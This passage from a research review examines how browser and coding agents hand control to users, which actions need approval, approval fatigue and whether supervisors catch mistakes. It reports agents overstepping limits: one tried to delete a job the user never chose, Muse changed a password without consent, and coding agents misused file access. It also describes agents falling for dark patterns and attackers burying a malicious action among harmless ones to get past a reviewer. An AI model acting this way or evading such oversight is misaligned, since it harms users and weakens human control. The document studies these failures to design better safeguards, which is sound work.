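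## How should control pass between person and agent during a task?

An agent should hand control to the person when it needs information that only they have, or when it reaches a step it can't do, such as a login. In small studies of older agents, occasional help of this kind raised success rates considerably. But agents often fail to ask for help when it would matter, and ask when it wouldn't.

### Who starts the handoff

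Either side can start a handoff. Mozannar and colleagues report that when 12 people tried Magentic-UI, eight stepped in because it was slow and at least seven because it seemed to be making a mistake. In one case, the agent took Monday's prices when the user wanted a weekend day. In another, it assumed that a user who wanted Seattle Aquarium tickets didn't live in Washington state. Three people also liked taking over because it let them make the decisions, and they would still have that reason with a better agent.

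Magentic-UI's lead agent can pass control to the user by asking a question or giving them a step to do, but it is instructed to try the other agents first. Mozannar and colleagues chose this rule through informal testing because they had no data on when best to interrupt the user. Five of the 12 participants would have liked more questions when a task was vague, and two preferred to answer several questions at once.

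Interrupting the agent works only if the person is watching and notices the problem, while a request for help works only if the agent recognises that there is a problem. The agent that accepted a fake success message in BreakingWeb would not have asked for help, because it had already declared the return finished.

### What a clean return requires

Suppose the museum asks for a login before payment. Five things have to happen if the agent is to carry on smoothly afterwards:

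1. The agent pauses, so that it and the user don't both click on the same page.
2. The user gets control of the agent's own browser, with the tickets still in the basket. Logging in on their phone wouldn't help, because the agent's browser would still be logged out.
3. The system records what the user changed. While logging in, they may also have moved the visit to the afternoon.
4. The agent observes the page again, because its last screenshot still shows the login form.
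5. The agent resumes from the new page, with the user's changes in its history.

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, sells Browser Run, a service that lets developers' programs control browsers in the cloud. Cloudflare (2026) showed a shopping agent that chose a product on Amazon and asked a person for help with the login. At the time, developers had to build the handoff themselves by sending someone a link to the browser and repeatedly checking whether they had finished. In July 2026, Cloudflare's *Browser Run adds structured handoff for Human in the Loop* announced commands for pausing and resuming.

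The company's documentation, Cloudflare's *Human in the Loop*, uses a GitHub login as its example:

1. The program opens GitHub's login page. It requests a link to the live browser with the command `Cloudflare.getLiveView` and sends the link to a person, for example by email.
2. It starts listening for an event called `Cloudflare.handoffComplete`, so that it can't miss the person's reply.
3. It sends `Cloudflare.handoff` with an instruction to log in and a time limit of ten minutes, then waits.
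4. The person opens the link, logs in and presses "Done" or "Failed".
5. The event tells the program whether the handoff succeeded. If it did, the program goes on to the profile settings page. If the person pressed "Failed" or ran out of time, the program reports the reason and closes the browser.

The person never gives the agent their password, but the agent continues in a browser logged in to the person's account. This kind of handoff therefore protects the password but doesn't limit what the agent can do next.

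The commands pause the agent, transfer control and resume the task, but the developer has to add a way to record what the person did and have the agent look at the page again. The completion event doesn't list the person's actions, and the example program assumes the login worked once the person presses "Done". In Cloudflare's older method, the program waits for a username to appear in a hidden field on GitHub's page, which stays empty until someone logs in. A developer could combine the two methods by checking that field after the person presses "Done".

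Mismatched time limits can also undermine a handoff. In the same example, the link expires after five minutes, but the program waits for ten. Someone who opened the email after seven minutes would presumably find an expired link while the program was still waiting.

*CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to produce the missing record. When a user rejects an action the agent proposed, a browser extension starts logging the user's clicks, typing and scrolling. These logs contain a lot of noise, such as the mouse passing over a link, so a language model rewrites them as a short list of actions in the agent's own format. When the user presses "resume", these actions are in the agent's history alongside its own. The history then shows that the user chose the afternoon on purpose, which makes the agent less likely to change the time back.

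Recording what users type conflicts with keeping it private. OpenAI said it didn't collect what users typed while they controlled ChatGPT agent's browser, so an agent designed this way has to look at the page to work out what has changed. Magentic-UI relies partly on users, showing a message that asks them to tell the agent about any changes.

A person who takes over also needs to know what the agent has been doing. Four participants in the Magentic-UI study found it easy to pick up a running task, often helped by the system's summaries, but two found it difficult. *Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers returning users a summary and a replay of the agent's actions.

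### How much a little help adds

The GAIA simulation with Magentic-UI, in which a language model played the user, also tested help during the task. In one test, the simulated user ran on GPT-4o, the same model as the agents, so its advantage was a human-written plan for solving each question, which the agents didn't have. In a second test, the simulated user had no plan but ran on a stronger model, o4-mini.

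| | Correct answers | Tasks in which the agent asked for help | Requests in each of those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No user | 30.3% | – | – |
| User on a stronger model | 42.6% | 4.3% | 1.7 |
| User with a written plan | 51.9% | 10% | 1.1 |

Requests for help can explain less than half of this improvement. The simulated user with a written plan raised the score by 21.6 percentage points, but the agent asked for help in only 10% of the tasks, so its requests could have added at most 10 points. The simulated user could also comment on the plan beforehand and supply the final answer when the agent gave none.

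Mozannar and colleagues describe the result as a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because a real user can step in without being asked. But it could also overstate that value, because real users rarely have a written solution in front of them and don't answer every question immediately. The simulated user also revealed the answer in about 6% of the tasks for which the agent produced one.

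In CowPilot, the agent highlights and explains its next action, then carries it out after five seconds unless the user objects. Three of the researchers acted as users on 27 tasks from WebArena, and the table shows the average results.

| | Tasks completed | Agent's steps per task | Person's steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 5.5 | – |
| GPT-4o with a person | 95% | 6.4 | 1.1 |
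| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 4% | 7.0 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B with a person | 81% | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Person alone | 89% | – | 9.9 |

With GPT-4o, people took only 15.2% of the steps and the success rate almost doubled. They usually stepped in when the agent repeated an action that didn't work or made an obvious mistake, such as opening "Customers" to look for an order. Their steps often came at the end of the task. The agent took the last step in 52% of the tasks, so a person took it in most of the other successful ones.

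Under this arrangement, people working with the much weaker Llama model took nearly half of the steps and still completed fewer tasks than they did on their own.

These numbers probably overstate CowPilot's performance, because its developers knew when it was likely to fail. With only 27 tasks, the six-point lead of a person and CowPilot together over a person working alone could be due to chance. The person's share of the steps also understates their effort, since they have five seconds to object to each action and so have to watch all of them.

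### Predicting when a person will step in

People would have less to watch if the agent could tell when they were likely to object. For *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected data on this by having 20 people use CowPilot. Each person did ten assigned tasks, such as finding a flight within a budget, and ten of their own choosing. The resulting record of 400 tasks shows who took each step.

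People stepped in to correct errors, deal with parts of a page that the agent couldn't operate, and enforce their preferences. Some discovered a preference only when the agent went against it. For example, users who asked for toothpaste without naming a brand might object to the one the agent picked.

Huq and colleagues measured how often each person intervened, how much they did, how late in the task they did it, and whether they gave control back. They then had an algorithm sort the participants into four groups:

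- **Hands-off** users almost never intervened.
- **Collaborative** users stepped in selectively and fairly early, then returned control.
- **Hands-on** users intervened often and alternated with the agent.
- **Takeover** users stepped in rarely and late, and tended to finish the task themselves.

The researchers set the number of groups at four, which left only about five of the 20 people in each, so other data might produce different types. It is also unclear how much work people did, because the paper's total of 1,476 human actions comes to 3.7 per task, but the paper reports averages of 1.6 for the set tasks and 0.9 for the others.

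To predict interventions, a model estimates this probability at every step:

$$p(y_t = 1 \mid o_t, \hat{a}_t, \tau_{t-1})$$

Here $y_t = 1$ means the user intervenes at step $t$. The model receives the current page $o_t$, the agent's proposed action $\hat{a}_t$, and the history $\tau_{t-1}$ of what the agent and the user have done so far. Huq and colleagues trained open models on the recorded tasks to signal either that the agent should ask the user or that it should continue.

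The predictions are weak. The paper's main reported improvement, 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points in accuracy, is over untrained versions of the models that did very badly. People intervened so rarely that a rule that always predicts no intervention matches the best trained model's accuracy of 85.3%. That model predicted eight of the about 37 interventions in the test data and raised about eight false alarms. Claude 4 Sonnet, without special training, predicted 12 but raised about 55 false alarms.

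PlowPilot is a version of CowPilot with the same underlying agent, but it prompts the user only when the model predicts an intervention. Sixteen people rated PlowPilot on six questions about effort, control and speed, and their ratings averaged 36.8% higher than those for CowPilot. Huq and colleagues call this result preliminary. Only four of the 16 had also used CowPilot, so most of the comparison is between different groups of people.

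Huq and colleagues attribute the higher ratings to the predictions, since nothing else about the agent changed. But the model misses about four interventions in five, so the agent can't often have asked at the right moment. Users may have preferred fewer interruptions. Comparing it with a version that asked equally rarely but at random times would show how much the predictions matter.

### Pausing for a choice of taste

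A user who can't easily see the page has little chance to step in on their own. *Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) began with a week-long study of four blind and low-vision people who used a browser agent for everyday tasks. The agent reported completing 484 requests but had done only 189 correctly. In 182 of the others, it had guessed at a preference or left a choice at its default setting. One participant asked for the cheapest sparkling water, and the agent picked one of several at the same price without mentioning that they differed in flavour and rating. Interviews suggested that in 95% of such cases the participants hadn't known there was a choice.

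Morae, the agent that Peng and colleagues then built, looks for such choices at every step. It checks whether several options fit the request and whether the request leaves out something the page requires. If so, it pauses and shows the options in a form that works with a screen reader. If it doesn't yet have enough details for an informed choice, it first gathers them and finishes any action that the choice depends on, such as sorting the products by price. In the museum errand, it would open the list of exhibitions and read the prices before asking which one the user wants.

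Peng and colleagues tested the timing of these pauses on 256 tasks, half of which contained a choice for the user. On those, Morae paused at exactly the right step 65.6% of the time, compared with 50.8% for OpenAI's Operator. A version of Morae that settled its list of checks on the first page paused at the right step only 32.3% of the time, which suggests that an agent can't anticipate all its questions at the start. On the tasks without a choice, Morae completed 44.8% and Operator completed 55.5%. About 40% of Morae's pauses were unnecessary or came too early.

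Ten other blind and low-vision people then tried three agents on nine tasks each. TaxyAI is the open-source agent on which Morae is based.

| | Morae | Operator | TaxyAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of nine | 5.5 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Choices that matched the user's preferences | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Seconds per task | 129 | 87 | 56 |
| Usefulness, out of seven | 6.5 | 5.6 | 3.2 |

All ten participants preferred Morae, even though it took about 50% longer than Operator. The pauses probably account for only part of that preference, because Morae also played sounds to indicate what it was doing, while Operator streamed pictures of its browser, which a screen reader can't read. One participant was happy to let the agent proceed alone but thought others might want more frequent pauses, and suggested letting users set the level.

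Blind users don't always want the agent to take over. In *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of computer-use agents for desktop programs, participants who got stuck often wanted to stay in control and have the agent tell them what had changed on the screen or where to find a hidden button.

### The choices a designer faces

Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, list the decisions involved in designing such interactions. They reviewed 11 agents, interviewed eight design and AI practitioners at a large technology company, and then had 20 people book holiday rentals or shop online with a mock agent. A researcher secretly played the agent, which let the team stage ambiguous requests, errors and risky moments.

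The list has 21 entries in four categories. The first covers how users give instructions, including when they can add to them and what happens if a request is ambiguous. The second covers what the agent shows of its plan, actions and reasoning. The third covers user control, and the fourth covers what users believe the agent can do and what it can reach.

Liang and colleagues name four controls for intervening during a task: the user can pause the agent, take over, demonstrate an action for the agent to learn from, or go back to an earlier step and have the agent continue from there. CowPilot and Magentic-UI offer the first two. Four participants in the Magentic-UI study asked for a way to go back, mainly to fix errors they had noticed late. Going back is easy while the agent is still comparing entry times, but doing so can't undo a payment.

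The 20-person study added no new entries to the list, so the list seems to cover most of what users care about in tasks like these. The list doesn't rank the options, and some of its example features are ideas the researchers hadn't seen in any product.

### When a question is worth the interruption

Suppose an agent that doesn't ask will choose wrongly with probability $u$, and a wrong choice costs the user $\ell$ minutes. If a question takes $q$ minutes of the user's time and the answer settles the matter, asking pays off when

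$$u\,\ell > q$$

In an invented example, asking the user a question takes half a minute, and buying the wrong non-refundable tickets is as bad as losing 20 minutes. The agent should then ask whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 2.5%. If it is only choosing how to sort a list, and a wrong choice wastes one minute, it should ask only when that chance exceeds 50%. An agent choosing between two exhibitions should ask, because it has no way to know which one the user would enjoy, so its chance of being wrong is well above 2.5%. Payments and other risky actions need their own rules, because an agent may be confident and still be wrong.

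Blocked steps are an even clearer case, because an agent that can't log in will fail unless someone helps. But the help may not work. Two participants in the Magentic-UI study solved a CAPTCHA by hand, and the site still blocked them.

Asking the user questions adds delay without helping when the agent could have found the answer itself, or when it understands the request but carries it out badly. The second problem is common even among recent models. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a language model played 44 different people, who put the same 74 tasks in their own words and answered the agent's questions. Across nine agents, the average share of requirements met fell from 69% with the original instructions to 44% with the simulated users. In 59.9% of the cases that lost points, the agent had acted on what the user asked for but still got something wrong.

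The agents also asked about the wrong things. Only 24% of their 609 questions concerned a requirement that the user had left out. When Li and colleagues required GPT-6 Astra to ask a question, it didn't recover the lost performance. Some of the apparent loss came from the scoring. In 11.2% of the cases, the agent stopped where the user had asked it to, and the benchmark counted that as a failure. In one of these, the agent prepared a job offer without sending it, and the simulated user gave it full marks.

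A question delays a task less if the agent can keep working while it waits for the answer. In the model of *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), an agent continues with whatever doesn't depend on the reply, and withdraws the question if it finds the answer in existing records before the user replies. *Calm Agent* (2026) recommends that non-urgent questions stay attached to their tasks until the user returns. In the museum example, the agent could compare entry times and ticket prices while it waits for an answer about the exhibition, though Saturday's tickets might sell out before the user replies.

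## Which actions should need the person's approval?

An agent should ask for approval when a mistake would be serious or hard to undo and the person has a fair chance of noticing it. Payments, messages to other people, deletions and disclosures of private data usually meet that test, while most clicks don't. Asking about much more than this can backfire, because people who get many harmless requests may stop reading them. Most of the evidence for this problem comes from agents that write software.

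### When a request is worth its cost

Eric Horvitz's 1999 work on mixed-initiative interfaces, in which a person and a program share control of a task, weighed the expected costs and benefits of interrupting someone. The earlier rule for questions does the same, but an approval request helps only if the person notices the mistake. An agent should therefore request approval when

$$q\,d\,L > c$$

Here $q$ is the chance that the proposed action is wrong, and $d$ is the chance that the person notices and refuses it. $L$ is the loss that a refusal would prevent, and $c$ is the burden of asking, both measured in the person's time.

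As an invented example, suppose an agent gets 2% of payments wrong, its user catches 60% of those when asked to approve them, and a wrong payment is as bad as losing an hour. Each approval request then saves an average of 0.02 × 0.6 × 60 = 0.72 minutes, or 43 seconds, well over the 10 seconds the interruption takes. If the user is tired and catches only 10% of wrong payments, a request saves 7 seconds, less than the interruption takes. Asking is worthwhile only if the user catches more than about 14% of wrong payments.

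The case for asking before buying the museum tickets is weaker. If buying the wrong ones is as bad as losing 20 minutes, a request saves about 14 seconds on average when the user catches 60% of the errors, and it stops being worthwhile when the user catches fewer than 42%. A request before clicking "Saturday" would waste time, because a wrong click takes perhaps ten seconds to correct. Even if the agent chose the wrong day one time in five, asking would save only about a second of correction time on average.

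Irreversibility is only a rough guide to the size of $L$, though designers concentrate on irreversible actions because nobody can reduce the loss afterwards. A user can't take back a thank-you message once the recipient has read it, but this rarely matters. A subscription that the user can cancel at any time may cost a lot if they don't notice it for a year.

### How an action guard sorts actions

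An action guard needs at least a rough estimate of these quantities for every action the agent proposes. In Magentic-UI, Mozannar and colleagues label each kind of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The guard requests approval for "always" actions and lets "never" actions run. For "maybe" actions, a language model decides case by case whether to involve the user.

The guard needs that middle label because the same action can have different effects. Clicking "Saturday" in the museum's calendar changes a selection, and clicking "Pay" spends money, but the agent issues the same command for both. The wording on a button isn't a reliable guide either, since "Continue" may open a summary page on one site and charge a saved card on another. Pressing Enter usually does no harm in a search box, but in a chat window it can send an unfinished message.

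Coding agents have a similar problem with the text commands they run on a computer. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. In 52 of them, a filter checked the text of a command but missed what the command would do. For example, a filter that blocks the usual command for deleting files may not recognise a short program that deletes them.

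A guard that knew exactly what each action would do would still have to decide which effects are risky, and people can reasonably disagree about that. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, instructed one AI reviewer to be cautious, one to be pragmatic and one to be strict about rules, then had all three label 125 actions proposed by a coding agent, many of them chosen to be difficult. The cautious reviewer called 45 actions safe, and the pragmatic one 87. Overall agreement among the three was 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. AI reviewers are a poor substitute for real people, but the result makes it plausible that a single setting would annoy some users with needless approval requests and let through actions that others consider risky.

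The guard also has to judge how much the user's original request permits. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes a case in which a user told Claude Code, the company's coding agent, "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared group of computers, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user hadn't chosen that job, and it might have belonged to someone else. A browser agent would face the same problem if a user asked it to cancel a museum booking and it found two.

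Anthropic treats anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user approves it. Under that rule, a request to "buy two tickets" would not authorise the agent to make a donation or create an account to get through the checkout.

### What current products ask about

Companies largely agree that agents should ask for approval in the obvious cases, such as purchases. In 2025, OpenAI's Operator asked users for approval before it placed an order or sent an email. Google's agent in Chrome asks before it makes a purchase or posts on social media, and Meta's Muse follows a similar rule. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products in April 2026 and found that 15 requested approval for actions during a task.

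Products differ more in what they forbid, what a user can allow permanently, and who decides on everything else. Anthropic's Claude Duet combines several kinds of rule, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* and The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic’s personal AI agent*.

| Duet's rule | Actions |
|---|---|
| Forbidden even if the user approves | Accessing someone else's account, trading securities, moving money between bank accounts |
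| Needs approval every time | Payments, creating accounts |
| Needs approval | Potentially sensitive messages, deleting information |
| An automated check decides | Other actions |

Anthropic said in its launch statement, quoted by ETV Bharat, that Duet is designed to ask before it "sends a message", without limiting this to sensitive messages. Users who rely on that wording may expect to see every message before it is sent, but the later description could allow Duet to send routine ones without asking.

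Requiring approval for every payment prevents a user from granting a standing permission and forgetting about it. Duet can buy from any online seller, but The Paypers' *Anthropic adds Stripe Link and MCP to Claude Duet* reports that the owner must approve each purchase before Duet pays with a virtual card. The same rules apply to routines Duet runs in the background, so a weekly order for office supplies would still need approval each week.

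The reason to forbid an action that the user is willing to approve is that approval prevents only the errors the user catches. Suppose a bank transfer takes three minutes by hand, an agent gets one transfer in a thousand wrong, and a wrong transfer is as bad as losing 200 hours. If the user catches 60% of errors, each approval request saves 7.2 minutes on average, so asking is clearly better than not asking. But missed errors still lose the user an average of 4.8 minutes per transfer, which is more than the three minutes the agent saves. With these invented numbers, the user should make the transfer themselves. A ban is harder to defend for a business owner who moves small sums between their own accounts every day and would notice a mistake immediately.

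Claude in Chrome has moved away from the approval rules of its 2025 pilot. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) record that in November 2025 the company added a "Follow a plan" option, which lets the agent complete a whole workflow without further requests once the user has approved a plan. @IT's *Claudeがブラウザを自律操作する「Claude in Chrome」一般提供 プロンプトインジェクションをどう防ぐ？* reports that Anthropic released the extension to all paying subscribers on 26 August 2026, with automatic approval. Software now compares each action with the user's original request, and users who prefer to approve actions by hand can turn this off. Anthropic says the extension either blocks a flagged action or pauses for the user's approval.

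This change has made one of Wang and colleagues' findings out of date. They reported that no product in their sample relied on a model to check whether actions matched the user's intent, and they took this as evidence that no design can remove people from such decisions. Their argument that only users know what they want still holds, but companies are now willing to let software do much of the checking.

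Lists of risky actions also leave gaps. Clubic's *Claude Duet, l’agent IA d’Anthropic qui prépare vos journées de travail* mentions that Muse changed a tester's password without consent before its launch. A guard that covered only emails and purchases would not stop a password change, which can lock the user out of an account.

For some actions, other people's consent matters as well as the user's. The browser built into Claude Code won't buy anything, create accounts or bypass CAPTCHAs unless the user agrees, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code now has a built-in browser*. Although users can consent to spending their own money, they can't consent on behalf of a website that uses a CAPTCHA to keep programs out.

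### Consent to share personal data

An agent can disclose private information without taking any action that looks risky, such as making a purchase or sending a message. For example, a screenshot of a museum's checkout page may contain the user's home address, and the agent may send that screenshot to the company that runs its model.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) began *PrivWeb* by interviewing 15 people in China who had used this kind of agent. Many didn't know what the agents collected or who received it. The interviewees saw the main risk as the contents of the screen, including account names and passwords on login pages. They wanted detailed control over their data but didn't want to spend their time managing it.

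PrivWeb, the browser add-on that the researchers then built, uses a language model on the user's own device to find private details on a page and hide them from the agent according to the user's preferences. Its response depends on how sensitive a detail is:

- For less sensitive details, it highlights them on the page and shows the options in a side panel. The agent carries on working, and the default setting protects the user's privacy.
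- For highly sensitive details, it pauses the agent and shows a prompt that the user must answer with "Allow" or "Deny".

The add-on follows the same logic as the approval rule. When the possible loss is small, it uses a cautious default, which takes none of the user's time. It asks the user only when the loss could be large enough to justify interrupting them.

Fourteen people tried PrivWeb on travel, shopping, entertainment and information tasks. They compared it with a version that gave no privacy notices and another that gave notices but no control. With PrivWeb, they felt their privacy was at less risk, were more satisfied overall, and reported no extra mental effort.

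The study measured how safe people felt, and they may have felt safer than they were. In a technical test, PrivWeb detected private information with an average accuracy of 75.4%. Its accuracy was 100% for addresses, locations, demographic details and health information, but lower for other kinds of data. If the add-on misses a detail, the agent can read it without the user's approval.

PrivWeb limits what the agent can see, while Duet's rules limit what it sends to others. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic instructs Duet never to share passwords, full card or bank account numbers, or government identification numbers, even if the user asks. Duet needs the user's explicit consent to share health or financial details. So if the museum asks for proof of eligibility for a disabled visitor's ticket, Duet should not send a medical letter without that consent.

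An instruction to send information can count as consent to send it, but an instruction to buy something doesn't remove the need to approve the payment. A person who writes "send this letter to the museum" has already chosen the document and the recipient, whereas "buy two tickets" is written before the person has seen the price, the extras or the refund terms. Asking for approval before payment lets them check these details.

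### The evidence on approval fatigue

The approval rule treats the user's catch rate as fixed, but it can fall as requests accumulate and the user scrutinizes them less, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic gives this as a reason for limiting Duet's requests, saying that "too many requests teach people to tap through them".

User review contributed to the problem in 105 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected. In 80 of those, the user had arranged for the agent to act without individual approval for each action. In 31, the approval request left out information the user needed. A few reports involved both problems. In one case, the agent asked for permission to run `python3 setup.py`, a routine command for installing software, without indicating what the code in the file would do.

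These figures don't show how often approval fails. People publish reports when something has gone wrong, so the collection contains few cases of someone reading a request and stopping a mistake. The 80 cases also don't show that people became less careful as they read more requests, because the users in those cases had chosen to stop receiving them. Zhong and colleagues attribute that choice to fatigue, because the alternative was to answer hundreds of requests in a session. That seems likely, though some users may have wanted speed from the start.

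Anthropic's engineers reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accept 93% of approval requests. This rate alone doesn't show that users are fatigued, because most requests concern harmless actions, which users should accept. If an agent were wrong in 2% of its requests, a user who caught every mistake would still approve 98% of them. To detect fatigue, researchers would need to know how many of the accepted actions were wrong, and whether users missed more mistakes later in a session.

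Turan explored what fatigue would do if it worked in a particular way. A computer program simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes until they reach a certain number of requests, which Turan calls their capacity $C$. After $\ell$ requests, the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \cdot \max(0,\, \ell - C)\bigr)$$

Turan combined a reviewer with a guard that gave each of 125 coding actions a risk score, and varied the score at which the guard asked for approval. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests, but catches 60% of dangerous actions by the 45th and only 20% from the 65th onwards.

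| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions sent for approval in the safest setting | Dangerous actions that got through in that setting | Dangerous actions that got through when the reviewer saw everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, safety rose at first as the guard asked about more actions, because it let fewer dangerous ones through by itself. Past a certain point, safety fell because the reviewer grew tired of the requests and approved dangerous actions.

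Turan states that this curve follows from the assumed decline in attention and that no human reviewer took part. The curve also depends on the number of requests. A simulated reviewer with a capacity of 125 or more would never tire, so the safest policy would be to show them everything. The size of the losses is less informative than the shape of the curve, because the guard was weak and many of the actions were deliberately hard to judge.

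The simulation does point to a harm that the simple approval rule leaves out. Beyond the reviewer's capacity, each extra request lowers the chance of catching a later mistake by two percentage points, until that chance reaches its minimum. In the invented payment example, each request puts an average of 72 seconds at stake (2% of an hour). If 20 more requests follow, one needless request increases the expected loss by 20 × 0.02 × 72 ≈ 29 seconds, almost three times the 10 seconds the user spends answering it.

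An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, a guard that asked for approval on 88% of routine actions let the malicious one through 40% of the time when 50 harmless actions came before it. A guard that asked for approval on 26% blocked the attacker until about 100 harmless actions came first. With enough harmless actions, both guards failed about 80% of the time.

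It is unclear how much of this applies to browser agents. A coding agent can run hundreds of commands in a session, while the museum errand needs perhaps one approval. Most people can also understand a request to pay for two tickets more easily than a programmer can understand a long command. Fatigue is therefore probably a smaller problem for occasional errands. But someone whose agent answers email, books travel and pays bills all day could receive as many requests as a programmer, and would lack a programmer's experience of checking a computer's work.

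### Fewer and better requests

Asking less often would help, but the guard would then have to identify the dangerous actions itself. Turan's guard couldn't do this well. To send every dangerous action to the reviewer, it also had to send nearly every safe one. Simple rules such as "ask before every payment" avoid the need for fine judgments, but they cause some unnecessary requests and miss some dangerous actions.

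Developers can also reduce the number of approval requests by making actions reversible. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds back an agent's changes until the user has reviewed them together at the end. The agent can inspect the effects of each command and undo its own mistakes. It still needs the user's approval before reading a sensitive file, because disclosing a secret can't be undone.

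On 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents using YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the harmful changes looked like part of the task, but YoloFS still held them back so the user could reject them. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded 99% of the time, as often as with the usual safeguards, and needed less input from the user.

A browser agent can prepare an action and hold back the final step for approval only where the website allows it. It can save an email as a draft or put museum tickets in a basket, which leaves the person a single important decision at the end. It can't hold back a payment once the museum's server has processed it.

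Approving a whole plan replaces many requests with one. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* says that users tend to want a say in the overall strategy more than in each step. But participants in He and colleagues' experiment trusted flawed plans about as often as good ones. Approving a plan also can't cover a charge that appears only at checkout.

When an agent books a museum visit, the user could approve a plan first and the payment later. The plan would limit the agent to the museum's own site and a maximum price. Within those limits, the agent could choose dates and fill in forms freely. Before paying, it would ask the user to approve only the details the plan couldn't settle, such as the date.

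Each remaining approval request can be more useful if it describes the action's effect. In one example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asked the coding agent Codex to replace one word in a file. The approval request showed a dense script with error checks and search commands, which was much harder to check than a description of the one-word change would have been.

Duet's approval requests show the proposed action, where it will take effect and its content, including any recipients. A good request before the museum payment would list the date, time, ticket type, total and refund terms. It should also highlight anything the user didn't ask for, such as a donation.

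These details should come from the checkout page where possible, because a request based on the agent's own notes would repeat any error in them. Anthropic keeps Duet's approval requests outside the model so that nothing the agent reads, such as a malicious page, can lead it to answer for the user. The description in the request could still be wrong.

More information takes longer to read. In the payment example, where an average of 72 seconds is at stake, five extra seconds of reading are worthwhile if they raise the user's catch rate by at least seven percentage points. A warning about an unexpected donation could easily do that, but a full page of terms and conditions probably wouldn't.

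A choice between yes and no can also force the user into a bad answer. If the tickets are right but the basket contains a donation the user doesn't want, they must either pay for it or give up the purchase. The request could let them remove the donation, choose another time or take over the browser. Similarly, when Duet's privacy check blocks a message, Duet can remove the sensitive content and submit the revised message for approval.

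Many products also let users allow an action permanently. In the Codex example, the user could choose to stop receiving approval requests for `sed -i`, the command that changed the word. But the same command can edit almost any file, so the user would be allowing far more than the one-word change they had seen. Wang and colleagues point out that such permissions keep widening what an agent may do, and that products lack a systematic way to narrow them again.

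A permanent permission spares the user all future requests, but it also means they can't catch a mistake before the agent acts. This is worthwhile for actions that wouldn't have justified a request under the approval rule anyway. In Anthropic's example, a user might always let Claude read their calendar but still require approval before it sends an invitation. A permission to buy tickets should at least specify the museum, set a maximum price and expire after Saturday.

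## Do people catch the agent's mistakes?

People often miss an agent's mistakes, even when checking its work is their only job. In experiments on finished web tasks, reviewers caught or corrected between 39% and 68% of wrong answers. Better displays made them faster and more confident but didn't clearly help them catch more errors. Watching an agent at work seems to protect people from some manipulative websites, partly because a worried viewer can stop the task.

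### Agents on manipulative websites

The museum's pre-ticked donation box is a dark pattern. In 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission and international consumer protection networks found at least one possible dark pattern on nearly 76% of the websites and apps they examined, according to *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025).

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared how agents, people, and people supervising an agent deal with dark patterns. The researchers built 16 mock shopping, social media and video sites, each with one dark pattern. One had a pre-ticked box for sharing the user's information, another slipped an extra item into the basket, and a third made an optional registration look compulsory.

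In the first phase, six agents attempted one task on each site. Four were general models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) that operated a browser through the Browser Use framework. The other two, OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's computer-use agent, were purpose-built commercial agents. The researchers told every agent it could stop if it felt stuck or didn't want to continue, because a person who gives up on a manipulative site also avoids its manipulation.

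Operator did best, avoiding 11 of the 16 patterns and stopping to ask the user about the other five. Anthropic's agent avoided ten, asked about four and fell for two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each fell for six, and none stopped to ask.

Much of the avoidance was accidental. No agent mentioned the manipulation in its written reasoning on more than six of the 16 sites, though written reasoning is an imperfect record of why a model acts. GPT-4o, for example, resisted a page designed to play on the user's emotions because it took the first item with a reasonable price. Agents also noticed some problems without fixing them. Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3 both noted that the box for sharing information was already ticked and left it that way, and Claude 3.7 saw a duplicate item in the basket and checked out anyway.

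Studies disagree about whether people resist dark patterns better than agents do. In *DECEPTICON* (2025), 200 people fell for them in 31% to 33% of tasks, and agents in more than 70%. *SusBench* (2025) found that 29 people and five agents avoided them about equally often. This matters for oversight because a supervisor is most useful when they notice things the agent misses. Both studies tested models from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. More capable models are not necessarily safer, though, since dark patterns in *DECEPTICON* worked better on larger models and on models that reasoned more.

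### Supervising Operator

In the second phase, 22 people used the same 16 sites. Each did eight tasks alone and eight while supervising Operator, without knowing that the study was about dark patterns. To supervise, they watched a recording of Operator doing the task, which they could pause to think. The study counted letting the recording play as approval and skipping it as disagreement with the agent.

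The table gives the percentage of people who avoided each pattern, along with what Operator had done by itself in the first phase.

| Dark pattern | Person alone | Person supervising | Operator by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad default, such as a pre-ticked box | 33.3 | 80.0 | Asked the user |
| Confusingly worded question | 45.5 | 81.8 | Asked the user |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0 | 50.0 | Asked the user |
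| Important information disguised | 20.0 | 33.3 | Asked the user |
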